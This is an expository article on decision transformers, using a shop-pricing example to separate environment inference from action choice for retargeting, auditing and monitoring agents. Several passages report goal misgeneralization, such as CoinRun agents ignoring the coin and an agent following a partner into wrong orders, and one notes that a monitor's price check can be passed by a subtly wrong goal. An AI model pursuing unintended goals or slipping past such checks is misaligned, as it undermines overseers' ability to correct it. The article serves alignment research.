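# Retargeting and auditing decision transformers through a separate environment-inference stage

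## Decision transformers and the two steps of inferring an environment and choosing an action

A decision transformer is a neural network that predicts actions from a sequence of past observations, actions and rewards. It uses the same architecture as large language models, and predicts the next action from this history much as a language model predicts the next word from the preceding text. Researchers have trained decision transformers to play video games, control simulated robots, navigate rooms and set prices. In many of these tasks, the right action depends on something the model isn't told at the start and can learn only from the history, such as where a reward is or how customers respond to a price. This suggests describing the process in two steps. The first, environment inference, works out what kind of environment produced the history, and the second, action selection, chooses what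 to do in that environment.

The two-step description matters to AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If one part of a network estimated the environment and another chose the action, people could inspect or change each part on its own. Whether trained networks divide this way is an empirical question.

### A small pricing task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OMGPT*, set out a general form of the problem. In each period a decision maker sees some context, chooses an action and receives an observation that includes a reward. A hidden parameter, called the environment here, fixes the probabilities of the contexts and the observations. It stays constant within a task but differs between tasks. In dynamic pricing, one of their examples, the action is a price, the observation is the number of units sold, and the reward is the revenue (price times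 units sold).

Suppose a shop faces one of two markets. In a price-sensitive market, a price of p dollars sells 10 − p units a day. In a loyal market, it sells 10 − p/2. Revenue peaks at a price of 5 in the sensitive market (five units, 25 dollars) and at a price of 10 in the loyal one (five units, 50 dollars). The shop charges 4 on the first day and sells eight units. The sensitive market would have bought only six, so unless demand varies a lot from day to day, the market is loyal and the shop should charge 10 tomorrow. If that inference is wrong and the market is sensitive, the shop will sell nothing at that price.

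### The 2021 decision transformer

In the narrow sense, "decision transformer" names the model that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed for offline reinforcement learning, the problem of learning to earn reward from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They rewrite every recorded step as a triple of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go at step t is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode:

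R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Anyone can compute this for stored data, because the episode is already over.

The network receives the last K steps as 3K input tokens. A separate linear layer for each kind of input turns it into a vector, to which a learned embedding of the time step is added. A causal mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones. At each state's position, the network predicts the action that followed. The training loss compares this prediction with the recorded action, using cross-entropy for discrete actions and mean squared error for continuous ones. The loss covers only actions. Chen and colleagues did not find that good performance required predicting states or returns as well.

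The network learns which action tended to come before a total reward of a given size. At deployment, the user enters a desired return and the starting state, the network outputs an action, and the environment sends back a reward and a new state. The surrounding program subtracts the reward from the target, R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t), appends the new values to the sequence and runs the network again for the next action. In the loyal market, a three-day target of 132 dollars falls to 100 after a first day at a price of 4, to 50 after a day at 10, and to zero after a second day at 10. Chen and colleagues illustrate the principle with shortest paths on a graph, where each step spent outside the goal node gives a reward of −1. They train only on random walks, with no expert demonstrations, and get optimal paths by requesting the highest possible return.

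The return-to-go specifies the goal, but it also carries information about the environment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest value concerns the future, since the difference between two successive values is a reward already received. They conclude that the earlier values are redundant, on the standard assumption that past rewards add nothing to what observations and actions reveal about the hidden state. That assumption fails for a shop that sees its revenue but no sales figures, because revenue of 32 dollars at a price of 4 identifies the loyal market. The latest value can also identify the market. Three days in the sensitive market bring in at most 75 dollars, apart from random variation, so in records from both markets a return-to-go of 132 occurs only in the loyal one. Given this value, a network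 that fits those records well will price for the loyal market before it has seen any sales.

### Training on optimal actions across many environments

Chen and colleagues define their problem for a single Markov decision process, meaning one fixed set of transition probabilities and rewards. Training can then build the environment into the weights, leaving little to infer at deployment. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different design, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), for environments the model has not encountered before.

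To build one training example, they draw a task from a wide distribution of tasks, record a dataset D of interactions with it (random behaviour will do), pick a query state s, and label that state with the action a* that is optimal for this task. Computing the label takes knowledge of the task. The network gets only D and s. Its loss is the sum, over every prefix D(j) holding the first j interactions, of

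−log M(a* | s, D(j))

where M is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled action. The prefixes train it to predict from short records as well as long ones. After training the weights stay fixed. In a new task D starts out empty, the model samples actions from its own predictions, and each finished episode goes into D, so all adaptation runs through the input.

The two designs therefore differ in what the label depends on. The 2021 model imitates whatever the recorded agent did and uses the return-to-go to pick out the better behaviour, whereas the DPT has no return-to-go because every label is already optimal. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) describe the return-conditioned model as a policy and the DPT as an algorithm that improves a policy from what it observes. They also distinguish the DPT from algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer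 to copy the moves of a learning algorithm. In algorithm distillation the label depends on the history so far, while a DPT's label depends only on the current state and the true environment.

In Dark Room, one of Lee and colleagues' test environments, an agent moves through a 10 × 10 grid and receives a reward of 1 only when it stands on an unmarked goal square. On goals held out of training, a DPT given records of random wandering with an average return of 1.1 earned an average return of 61.5. When the record contained a step onto the goal, the agent walked straight there.

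Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* that some other decision rule generates the histories the model is trained on, whereas its own actions generate the histories it sees at deployment. In the inference step, the model may therefore have to identify the environment from a kind of history it never saw in training. The paper's solution is to mix histories from the partly trained transformer into the training data.

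### The two-step picture

Written out, the picture is:

inferred environment = inference(history)

action = decision rule(current situation, inferred environment, goal)

The inferred environment may be a single best estimate or a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible environment given the history. In a clean split, the history affects the action only through the inferred environment and the current situation, and the goal enters only at the decision rule. In a partial split, some of the history affects the action by another route, or the goal affects what the network infers, as the 132-dollar target did.

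The training loss does not require a split of either kind. In Wang and colleagues' version, the loss compares the network's output for a history with the optimal action and averages over tasks and time steps. The hidden parameter helps generate both the history and the optimal action, but the network never has to output it. Two networks that choose the same actions on the training histories have the same loss, even if they compute those actions differently. For example, one might estimate the slope of demand and solve for the best price, while another might use a shortcut: if a price of 4 sells more than seven units, charge 10; otherwise, charge 5. In *OMGPT*, Wang and colleagues list a direct mapping from history to action among the advantages of the approach.

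Even a network that predicts optimal actions perfectly may not be able to identify the environment. A third market that buys 20 − 2p units has a best price of 5, the same as the sensitive market, so once only these two markets remain possible, training on optimal prices doesn't require the network to distinguish them. A shop that wanted to sell eight units a day would need to distinguish them, because it should charge 2 in the sensitive market and 6 in the third. Lee and colleagues write that a DPT can be viewed as learning a posterior over optimal actions. Such a posterior can be much coarser than a posterior over environments.

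Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out what it computes. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a quantity, such as the slope of demand, from the network's internal activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but the network might not use it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can use activation patching, in which they replace activations in one run with those from another and see what changes in the output.

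### Where the goal sits

The formula gives the goal a slot of its own. Real systems keep it in at least three places.

A model can take its goal as an input, such as a return-to-go or a written instruction. Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found it highly correlated with the return the model achieved on every task they tried. But a return-to-go sets only how much reward to aim for. Whoever computed the returns in the training data had already decided what counts as reward, so a pricing model trained on revenue can be given a target of 50 or 132 dollars but has no input for "sell eight units".

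The goal can also be part of the inferred environment. Lee and colleagues define a task to include its reward function, and Lin and colleagues define an environment as transition probabilities together with rewards. In Dark Room, the layout and the effects of movement are the same in every task and only the goal square varies, so inferring the environment means inferring the goal. In the pricing task, by contrast, the objective is fixed because revenue is always price times units, and the unknown part is how customers behave.

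The goal can also be in the weights. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. The agents had no goal input, so training had put whatever they pursued into their weights. This is partly true of a DPT, which infers the reward function from its record but gets its disposition to maximise that reward from the training labels.

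CoinRun also provides the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the failure to a proxy goal that favours behaviour similar to the intended goal's during training but different behaviour afterwards. In the two-market shop, "sell five units" is such a proxy for "maximise revenue", because the revenue-maximising price sells five units in both markets. In a new market that buys 16 − p units, maximising revenue leads to a price of 8 and revenue of 64, while selling five units leads to a price of 11 and revenue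 of 55.

The inferred environment corresponds to the agent's knowledge, and the decision rule to its goal, only if the agent does not infer rewards. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they write that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. But they separate dynamics from rewards, whereas the two-step picture separates inferring the environment from choosing an action. In Dark Room, the agent infers rewards as part of the environment, so overwriting the inferred environment would change the agent's goal, and freezing it to preserve the agent's knowledge would also freeze the goal.

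An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong goal from a wrong inference about the environment. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulating negative rewards, even though its observations included past reward. Shah and colleagues interpret this as an unintended goal of imitating the partner. It is also possible that the agent still aimed for the correct order but inferred the wrong one, because the partner's path had been reliable evidence in training and the agent had learned to give the rewards too little weight. This would call for a different remedy, since the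 fault would be in environment inference rather than in the goal.

Better inference does not help if the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a learned model of the world and its reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate model of transitions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a shop that wrongly aims to sell exactly five units will hit that target more reliably if it knows its customers better.

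### Three proposed uses

According to the proposal, a clean split would help alignment in three ways. The first is retargeting, which means changing the goal without changing the agent's knowledge of the environment. In the loyal market, replacing "maximise revenue" with "sell eight units" would leave the estimate of demand as it is and move the price from 10 to 4. The second is auditing, which means reading and checking the inferred environment or the goal, before or after the agent acts. A manager who saw "loyal" in a market she knew to be sensitive could stop the price of 10 before any customer saw it. The third is detecting goal misgeneralization. If the shop's estimate of the new market is correct and the price still comes out at 11, the error must lie in the goal or in the rule that turns the goal into a price.

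## What theory says an exact separation would guarantee

All three uses assume that the network infers its environment in one step and chooses an action in a separate one. Training pushes a decision-pretrained transformer towards a rule with these two steps, but a network can match the rule's outputs without separating them. The guarantees below therefore apply to a network only if its internal computation divides the same way.

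### The Bayes-optimal rule

Wang and colleagues define the Bayes-optimal rule as the one that picks the action with the smallest expected error, averaging over the environments that the history leaves possible:

action(H) = the a that minimises Σ P(e | H) × loss(a, a*(e))

H is the history, including the current context. The sum runs over environments e, and a*(e) is the optimal action in e. The posterior P(e | H) is the inference part, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

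P(e | H) ∝ P(e) × P(H | e)

where P(e) is the share of training tasks that come from e, and P(H | e) is the probability that e would produce the recorded contexts and observations, given the actions taken. The minimisation is the decision part. The history reaches it only through the posterior and the current context, and the goal enters only there, by fixing which action counts as optimal. The rule therefore meets the definition of a clean split.

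Wang and colleagues prove that no other function of the history has a lower expected training loss. This holds whatever rule chose the actions in the training histories, as long as that rule used only the history. Lin and colleagues prove that supervised pretraining leads a transformer that can represent the target to imitate the labelling expert's average behaviour given the history. For a DPT, that average is taken over the posterior. For algorithm distillation, the target is the source algorithm, which need not contain a posterior.

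A smaller version of the pricing task gives the rule some numbers. Demand is α − βp, where p is the price, and never falls below zero. There are two possible environments, E1 = (1, 1) and E2 = (1, 2), where each pair gives α and β. Revenue is p(α − βp), which peaks at p = α/(2β), so the best price is 0.50 in E1 and 0.25 in E2. If the two markets start out equally likely and the sales so far are nine times as probable in E1, the posterior puts 0.9 on E1. Under squared loss the rule averages the best prices:

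0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475

Wang and colleagues show that changing the loss changes the decision part while the posterior stays the same. Absolute loss gives the posterior median, which is 0.50 here. Cross-entropy over a list of prices gives posterior sampling, so the shop charges 0.50 nine times in ten and 0.25 otherwise.

Expected revenue peaks at a price of about 0.455, slightly different from all of these, because the same miss costs twice as much in E2. Missing the best price by some amount costs β times the square of that amount. The difference in revenue is tiny (0.2273 against 0.2268), but it matters to anyone trying to infer a goal from a price.

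In Wang and colleagues' pricing simulations, the trained transformer's prices nearly matched the Bayes-optimal ones, but this compares only outputs. The next three derivations assume that the separation is exact.

### Changing the goal

Suppose the shop begins to pay 0.20 for every unit it sells and wants to maximise profit, (p − 0.2)(α − βp). The best price rises by half the cost in each market, to 0.60 in E1 and 0.35 in E2. The belief in E1 stays at 0.9, because neither the prior nor the probability of past sales depends on what the shop wants. Averaging the two prices with this belief as the weight gives 0.575, and the shop needs no new sales data to find it.

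How well the retargeted shop does depends on how good its belief is. A short proof bounds the damage from a bad one. Let r(e, a), the reward for action a in environment e, lie between 0 and B, and let V(b, a) be its average under belief b. Measure the gap between two beliefs by their total variation distance:

TV(b, b′) = ½ Σ |b(e) − b′(e)|

Let a be the best action under b, and a′ the best action under b′. An agent that acts on b′ when it should have acted on b loses

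V(b, a) − V(b, a′) = [V(b, a) − V(b′, a)] + [V(b′, a) − V(b′, a′)] + [V(b′, a′) − V(b, a′)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because a′ is the best action under b′. Each of the other two is the difference between the averages of a single quantity under two beliefs. Since that quantity lies between 0 and B, the averages differ by at most B × TV(b, b′). The total loss is therefore at most 2B × TV(b, b′).

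The proof does not depend on what r rewards. A belief's distance from the correct one is the same for revenue as for any other goal over the same environments, so the same bound applies to every goal with the same range. In the shop, B is 0.25, the highest revenue that either market allows. Acting on a belief of 0.8 in E1 when 0.9 is correct gives a distance of 0.1 and a bound of 0.05, while the actual loss is about 0.0016.

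The bound is loose here, but the factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Suppose one action earns B in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. If the correct belief is certain of the first environment but the agent considers the second very slightly more likely, the distance is barely above one half and the agent loses all of B. Beyond a distance of one half, the bound exceeds B and guarantees nothing.

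One of the two conditions on this result is that the decision part must maximise expected reward for the new goal, and the proof doesn't supply one that does. The shop has a formula for it, but in a trained network the map from belief to price is encoded in weights fitted to revenue. Retargeting the network therefore requires either a goal input that it follows or a new map trained on top of the old belief.

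The other condition is that the agent makes a single decision. When it acts repeatedly, its actions also determine what it learns. Wang and colleagues prove that under squared loss the Bayes-optimal rule can lose a constant amount in every period, because it never experiments. Suppose a shop is undecided between two markets, (1, 1), where the best price is 0.50, and (1.8, 3), where it is 0.30. The shop charges the average, 0.40, and at that price both markets buy 0.6 units. Sales then don't show which market is real, so the shop charges 0.40 indefinitely. If the shop pays a unit cost of 0.20, it charges 0.50 instead, the two markets buy 0.5 and 0.3 units, and sales begin to show which market is real. So even with an exact separation, changing the goal can change later beliefs by changing the data the agent collects.

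Wang and colleagues didn't observe the constant loss in their trained transformers. Their explanation is that a network's small deviations from the rule serve as experiments.

### Checking the belief

If the separation is exact, an auditor can inspect the belief about the environment before the model acts. The past affects the decision only through that belief and the current situation, so an auditor who has checked both doesn't need to check the rest of the history.

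If the true market is E2, the price of 0.475 sells 0.05 units and earns 0.024 out of a possible 0.125. A manager who knows that the market is E2 can see the 0.9 and replace it with certainty in E2, and the same decision part will then output 0.25. The relative loss would be larger under the profit goal, where the price of 0.575 would earn nothing because nothing sells in E2 above 0.50. Correcting the belief fixes the price for both goals, whereas a manager who checked prices instead would have to work out the right price for each goal separately.

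The bound also limits the loss that a disagreement about the environment can cause. An auditor who has a belief she trusts and accepts a loss of at most 0.01 can approve any action that is optimal for a belief within 0.02 of hers. Because the bound is loose in this example, she would flag many actions whose loss is acceptable.

An auditor needs information from outside the agent's history to tell whether the agent's belief matches the real market. Suppose the agent assigns E1 a probability of 0.9. If the prior is accurate, one in ten such histories comes from E2, so the belief isn't a mistake merely because the market turns out to be E2. An auditor with only the same sales records and the same prior can recompute the posterior and catch a faulty calculation, but she needs something else, such as a customer survey, to discover that this is the one case in ten. She also needs outside information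 to detect a market that was missing from training. If the real market is (1, 4) and the prior covers only E1 and E2, the posterior still divides all of its probability between those two, and may put nearly all of it on one.

### Checking the goal

A monitor that can read the belief can compute the action that the intended goal implies and compare it with the action the agent chose. With a belief of 0.9 in E1 and revenue as the goal, the expected price is 0.475. If the shop charges 0.575, it is not setting its price by averaging revenue-maximising prices. The price alone would show this, because no mixture of E1 and E2 gives an average above 0.50. A price of 0.35, however, fits both a revenue-seeking shop with a belief of 0.4 in E1 and a profit-seeking shop that is certain of E2, and the monitor can tell them apart by reading the belief.

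Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this problem can be fully solved only when the optimal policy is known for several environments. As with the earlier goal of selling five units, a shop that aims to sell exactly half a unit charges the same prices in E1 and E2 as one that maximises revenue. With a clean split, the monitor can tell the two goals apart without waiting for a third market. It can set the belief to (2, 2) and check the output, which is 0.50 for the revenue goal and 0.75 for the half-unit goal.

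The monitor needs the decision rule as well as the goal. A shop that charges 0.455 has the intended goal, but it maximises expected revenue instead of averaging the best prices. To avoid flagging it, the monitor must tolerate a deviation of 0.02. But a shop that wrongly behaved as if each unit cost 0.04 would also shift its price by 0.02, so it could pass the same test.

### Facts that the training goal does not need

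So far the belief has covered both α and β. Training on revenue-maximising prices doesn't ensure this, because the best price depends only on the ratio α/β, as the 20 − 2p market illustrated earlier. The best price is 0.50 whether (α, β) is (1, 1) or (2, 2). The table gives the best price for four goals in three markets.

| Goal | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise revenue | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
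| Maximise profit at a unit cost of 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sell exactly 0.5 units | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sell exactly 0.3 units | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Suppose the owner of a revenue-trained shop now wants to sell exactly 0.3 units. The right price is 0.70 in market (1, 1) and 0.85 in market (2, 2), but if the belief merges the two, no decision part can choose between these prices. Charging 0.70 in (2, 2) sells 0.6 units, and charging 0.85 in (1, 1) sells 0.15. At best, the shop's belief is split evenly between two markets that its history had already distinguished. That belief is at a distance of one half from the correct one, so the earlier bound rises to B.

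The profit goal still works after the merger, because its best price also depends only on the ratio. But a goal can resemble the training goal and still fail. Suppose the shop pays a daily rent of 0.20 and has the option to close. The most it can earn before rent is 0.16 in (1, 1) and 0.32 in (2, 2), so it should close in the first market and stay open in the second. The owner still wants profit, but the decision now depends on the size of the market, which the merged belief omits. For the same reason, the monitor can't set the belief to (2, 2) in a network that doesn't represent it separately from (1, 1).

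The training loss affects which facts matter. A network trained to fit best prices under squared loss needs only their average. For an even belief between (1, 1) and (1, 2), that average is 0.375, and it stays the same if (2, 2) replaces (1, 1). If the network were trained on revenue instead, the right price would be 0.333 for the first belief and 0.375 for the second, because a pricing error loses more revenue in a larger market. Training on revenue would therefore reward some knowledge of market size whenever the ratio is uncertain.

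Squared loss also doesn't force a network to discard the size. A transformer processes the whole sales record again at each step and may well estimate α and β to get their ratio, but training doesn't penalise it for failing to. Wang and colleagues describe an extension that adds a second output to predict the next observation and includes the prediction error in the loss. They propose it for shops that need demand forecasts to plan production, but it would also penalise merging (1, 1) with (2, 2), since a price of 0.50 sells half a unit in the first and a whole unit in the second.

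*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of which environments an agent may merge. The agent receives its goal as an input but must infer from its history which of several environments it is in. The reward function is the same in all of them. Two environments are called control-equivalent if, for every goal in a given family and in every state, the same actions are near-optimal in both. With revenue as the only goal and no tolerance for error, (1, 1) and (2, 2) are control-equivalent.

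Their first theorem covers the opposite case, where two environments require different actions at a state that every near-optimal policy is likely to reach. The agent's memory at that state must then differ between the two environments. For example, suppose a shop can charge only 0.25 or 0.50 and, after some sales, comes within 0.01 of the best expected revenue whether it faces E1 or E2. The wrong price costs 0.0625 in E1 and 0.125 in E2, so the shop charges 0.50 at least 84% of the time in E1 and at most 8% of the time in E2. Since the price depends on the past only through memory, the two distributions of memory states must be at least 0.76 apart in total variation. The proof uses the same inequality as the retargeting bound, applied in the other direction.

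Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork and the hidden environment determines whether the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. Agents without memory reached the requested end in 19% of trials, and agents with memory did so in 75% to 88%. On an agent's first arrival at the fork, a linear probe could not distinguish the two environments. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probe identified the environment correctly at least 97% of the time for every agent with memory. A recurrent agent given the environment's identity still succeeded in only 78% of trials, so some failures must come from training problems unrelated to inference. This makes the success rates a weaker test of the theorem than the probes.

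These results set a minimum that depends on the goals. Nayebi (2026) observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent keeps a distinction its goals never test.

### Training on one goal and on many

If a single goal leaves gaps in the belief, more goals should fill them. In the shop, two are enough. The revenue-maximising price p₁ reveals α/β, and the price p₂ that sells 0.3 units reveals (α − 0.3)/β. Together they give

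β = 0.3 / (2p₁ − p₂)

which is 1 for prices of 0.50 and 0.70, and 2 for prices of 0.50 and 0.85. A network that prices correctly for both goals must distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 2).

Richens and colleagues prove a much broader result of this type. Their environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, with transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the state fully, follows a deterministic policy and takes a goal as input. Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the agent may face a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Competence means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The policy of such an agent then determines an estimate of every transition probability P,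 with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, that is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals, even if it fails often.

The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. To estimate the chance that an action leads to a certain state, it uses a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways: at most k of a series of attempts lead to that state, or more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. With 20 attempts and a true probability of 0.3, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 6, which gives an estimate of 6/20. A small set of such goals is enough, so training on "many goals" need not mean training on all of them.

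Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they tested failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't cover the shop directly. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be met at the next step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. A shop that sets each day's price for that day's revenue is similarly short-sighted. α/β can still be recovered from its policy, but only because the best price varies continuously with the market, unlike the yes-or-no goals in the theorem.

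Assuming full observation is a more serious limit, since a decision transformer has to infer its environment from partial evidence. Several papers from 2026 relax this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals in that proof refer to hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result need not hold for goals stated in terms of observations. An agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal for all of those goals without knowing anything about the underlying world.

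Nayebi states goals in terms of observations and requires only good average performance. Each goal is a bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Even if the agent bets perfectly at even odds, its choices show only whether the probability it assigns to each event is above or below one half. Varying the odds recovers the probabilities. The type of goal therefore matters as well as the number, because a few bets at other odds could provide information that a thousand even-odds bets would miss.

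Yamin and colleagues again study the setting closest to a decision transformer, in which the agent must infer a hidden environment. Their second theorem adds probe goals, each rewarding a particular outcome one step ahead. If the agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for every probe goal, some decoder can recover the next-step probabilities from that memory. The decoder's accuracy depends on how precise the value estimates are and how well the probe goals cover the possible outcomes.

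For retargeting, these results favour training with the goal as an input and varying the goal enough to test the facts that future goals will depend on. They also suggest an audit that needs no access to a network's internals, in which the auditor gets the shop's prices under two goals and solves for the α and β they imply. The original theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the true environment, which a capable agent must have learned, but an auditor wants to know what the agent believes, especially when it is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model.

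None of this establishes an exact separation. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A network trained on many goals could encode every fact needed for a new goal and still use a separate computation to choose actions for each goal. Overwriting one internal estimate would then correct its behaviour for some goals but not others.

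## Probing studies that read the inferred environment inside trained models

Researchers can use linear probes as a first check of whether a network holds an estimate of its environment, and at what depth. At each layer, they fit one probe to the activations to predict, for example, the slope of demand, and another to predict the price. If the network infers the slope before choosing the price, the slope should become readable at an earlier layer than the price.

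In earlier work, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese manually analysed a one-layer decision transformer on a simple gridworld task and traced some of its behaviours to individual components. Particular combinations of return-to-go and observation triggered these behaviours, so the analysis is mainly about how a goal and a situation together select an action. The evidence on inferring a hidden environment comes from later probing work.

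### Demand and price, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on pricing tasks in which half the markets had linear demand and half had what they call square demand. They then sampled 500 histories of 100 periods each and examined the activations at the last context, the position from which the network outputs its next price.

They first plotted these activations with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that similar ones stay close together. The two types of demand were not clearly separated in the input or the first layer, but they formed distinct groups by layer 2. The training labels didn't identify the type of demand, so the network must have learned the distinction because it helps predict the best price.

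Wang and colleagues fitted probes to predict the type of demand, the demand parameters and the optimal price, using 1,024 histories from random environments, and tested them on 256 others. The error for the type was small after layer 1, while the error for the parameters became small only after layer 7. A statistician would likewise choose a kind of model before estimating its coefficients. The error for the optimal price fell at about the same rate as the error for the parameters until layer 7, and then both levelled off.

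Wang and colleagues take the parallel fall as a sign that choosing a price is closely tied to inferring the environment, but they state that they cannot establish a causal relationship. The network might compute the price from the parameters, or it might compute both from a common summary of past sales, in which case overwriting the parameters would not change the price. Any two quantities that become easier to read as the network processes the history will have similar curves.

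If the network followed a strict two-step order, the parameters would be readable at layers where the price is not. The type of demand does become readable first, but the parameters don't. The two-step picture could still hold, because successive layers could refine a rough estimate and a rough price together. But the curves show no layer where the network has finished inferring and has yet to start choosing, which would be the obvious place to cut it. Wang and colleagues also rescaled each error to lie between 0 and 1, so the curves show when each quantity becomes easier to read, but not which one the probe reads more accurately.

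After layer 9, the errors for the parameters and the price diverge. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network discarding information it no longer uses, since the best price under linear demand depends only on the ratio of the parameters. If they are right, the layer at which someone attaches a new decision rule matters for retargeting. They did not test this, but a rule trained on the final layer to sell exactly 0.3 units might lack the size of the market, even though layers 7 to 9 still held it.

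They did train the version with a second output for demand forecasts, in markets with eight unknown parameters. With fewer than ten past sales, the network forecast demand better than ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. With more than ten, the two did about equally well. When the markets mixed linear and square demand, the network was slightly worse than ridge in the linear ones and far better in the square ones. A manager can check such a forecast against the next day's sales, whereas fitting a probe requires markets whose true parameters she already knows. But the price comes from a separate output layer, so a correct forecast does not guarantee that the price depends on it.

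### Changing the context and changing the market

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network's action has the two-step form, in which a decision rule takes the current context and an estimate made from the past as inputs. They used the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand and pays for every unit left over and every unit short.

During training, the context was always a fixed function of the past, so the network saw each past with only one context. The test replaced the context with a random number between 0 and 10 and left the past unchanged. In 1,000 sampled environments, this changed most of the optimal orders. The network's orders changed accordingly and still clustered around the optimal ones, though with more spread than before.

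A network that had memorised pairs of past and context could not have done this, so the experiment is good evidence that the context has its own route to the action. It is weaker evidence about the estimate, because the two-step form allows the estimate to be any function of the past. If the estimate can be the whole past, every network fits the two-step form. To show that the past affects the action through something narrower, an experiment would have to keep the context fixed and swap one past for another that supports the same belief. A network that cleanly separates the two steps would then choose the same action.

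Other tests changed the markets. In training, demand depended on six features of the context, each with its own α between 0.5 and 1.5 and β between 0.05 and 1.05. Wang and colleagues raised both ranges by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and measured regret, the revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the market. Performance declined at the two larger shifts, while narrowing the ranges reduced regret slightly. When they made sales more or less noisy than in training, the network still had lower regret than the standard pricing algorithms at every noise level.

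They explain the decline by saying that the shifted markets may have optimal prices the network never met in training. This is doubtful. The optimal price is α·X/(2β·X), where X is the context. If the features in X are never negative, the price must lie between the smallest α over twice the largest β and the largest α over twice the smallest β. That range is 0.24 to 15 in training and 0.37 to 1.19 after a shift of 1. The optimal prices in the shifted markets were therefore possible in training, even though the markets themselves were not, so the fault could just as well lie in the inference. Probing the network in the shifted markets would help distinguish these two explanations, but the published results for these markets cover only regret and the distance from the optimal price.

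### The same belief under different objectives

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, study the two steps with a task in which they can compute the correct belief exactly. They describe an interactive learner by a state s that sums up the evidence, an update rule U and a decision rule G:

a(t) is drawn from G(s(t))

s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t), x(t))

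Here a(t) is the action and x(t) is its result. They point out that every policy fits this scheme if the state can be the whole history, which is the same loophole as in the newsvendor test. They also prove that a transformer can approximate any sufficiently smooth learner of this kind over a fixed number of steps. The proof constructs such a transformer by hand, so it does not show what training produces.

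In the Bayesian tool selection task, an agent must name which of four possible targets is hidden. It can first call any of six tools. Each call costs one or two units from a budget and returns one of three results, with probabilities that depend on the target. The prompt lists these probabilities, the costs and the prior, all of which vary from episode to episode so that the agent can't rely on a fixed script. A correct answer earns slightly less for every unit spent. The smallest state sufficient for optimal play consists of the posterior over the four targets, the number of calls left and the remaining budget.

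The hidden target corresponds to the environment here, but inferring it is easier than inferring the market in pricing because the prompt contains everything needed to apply Bayes' theorem. A pricing network has to learn the prior over markets during training.

Wu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on this task by reinforcement learning, without showing them correct actions or posteriors. One group received a reward only for the final outcome. Another received a reward after each step, based on an automatic verifier's judgment of immediate progress, with no credit for later progress. Suppose the four targets are equally likely, two calls remain and the penalty for each call is small. One tool reliably narrows the targets to two, which raises the best guess to 50%, and a follow-up call would then identify the target. Another tool raises the best guess to 60% at once, but a follow-up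 call would not improve it. An agent that plans ahead calls the first tool, while one that values only the next step calls the second. Across 256 sampled tasks, exact planning earned an average reward of 0.770, compared with 0.716 for a one-step rule.

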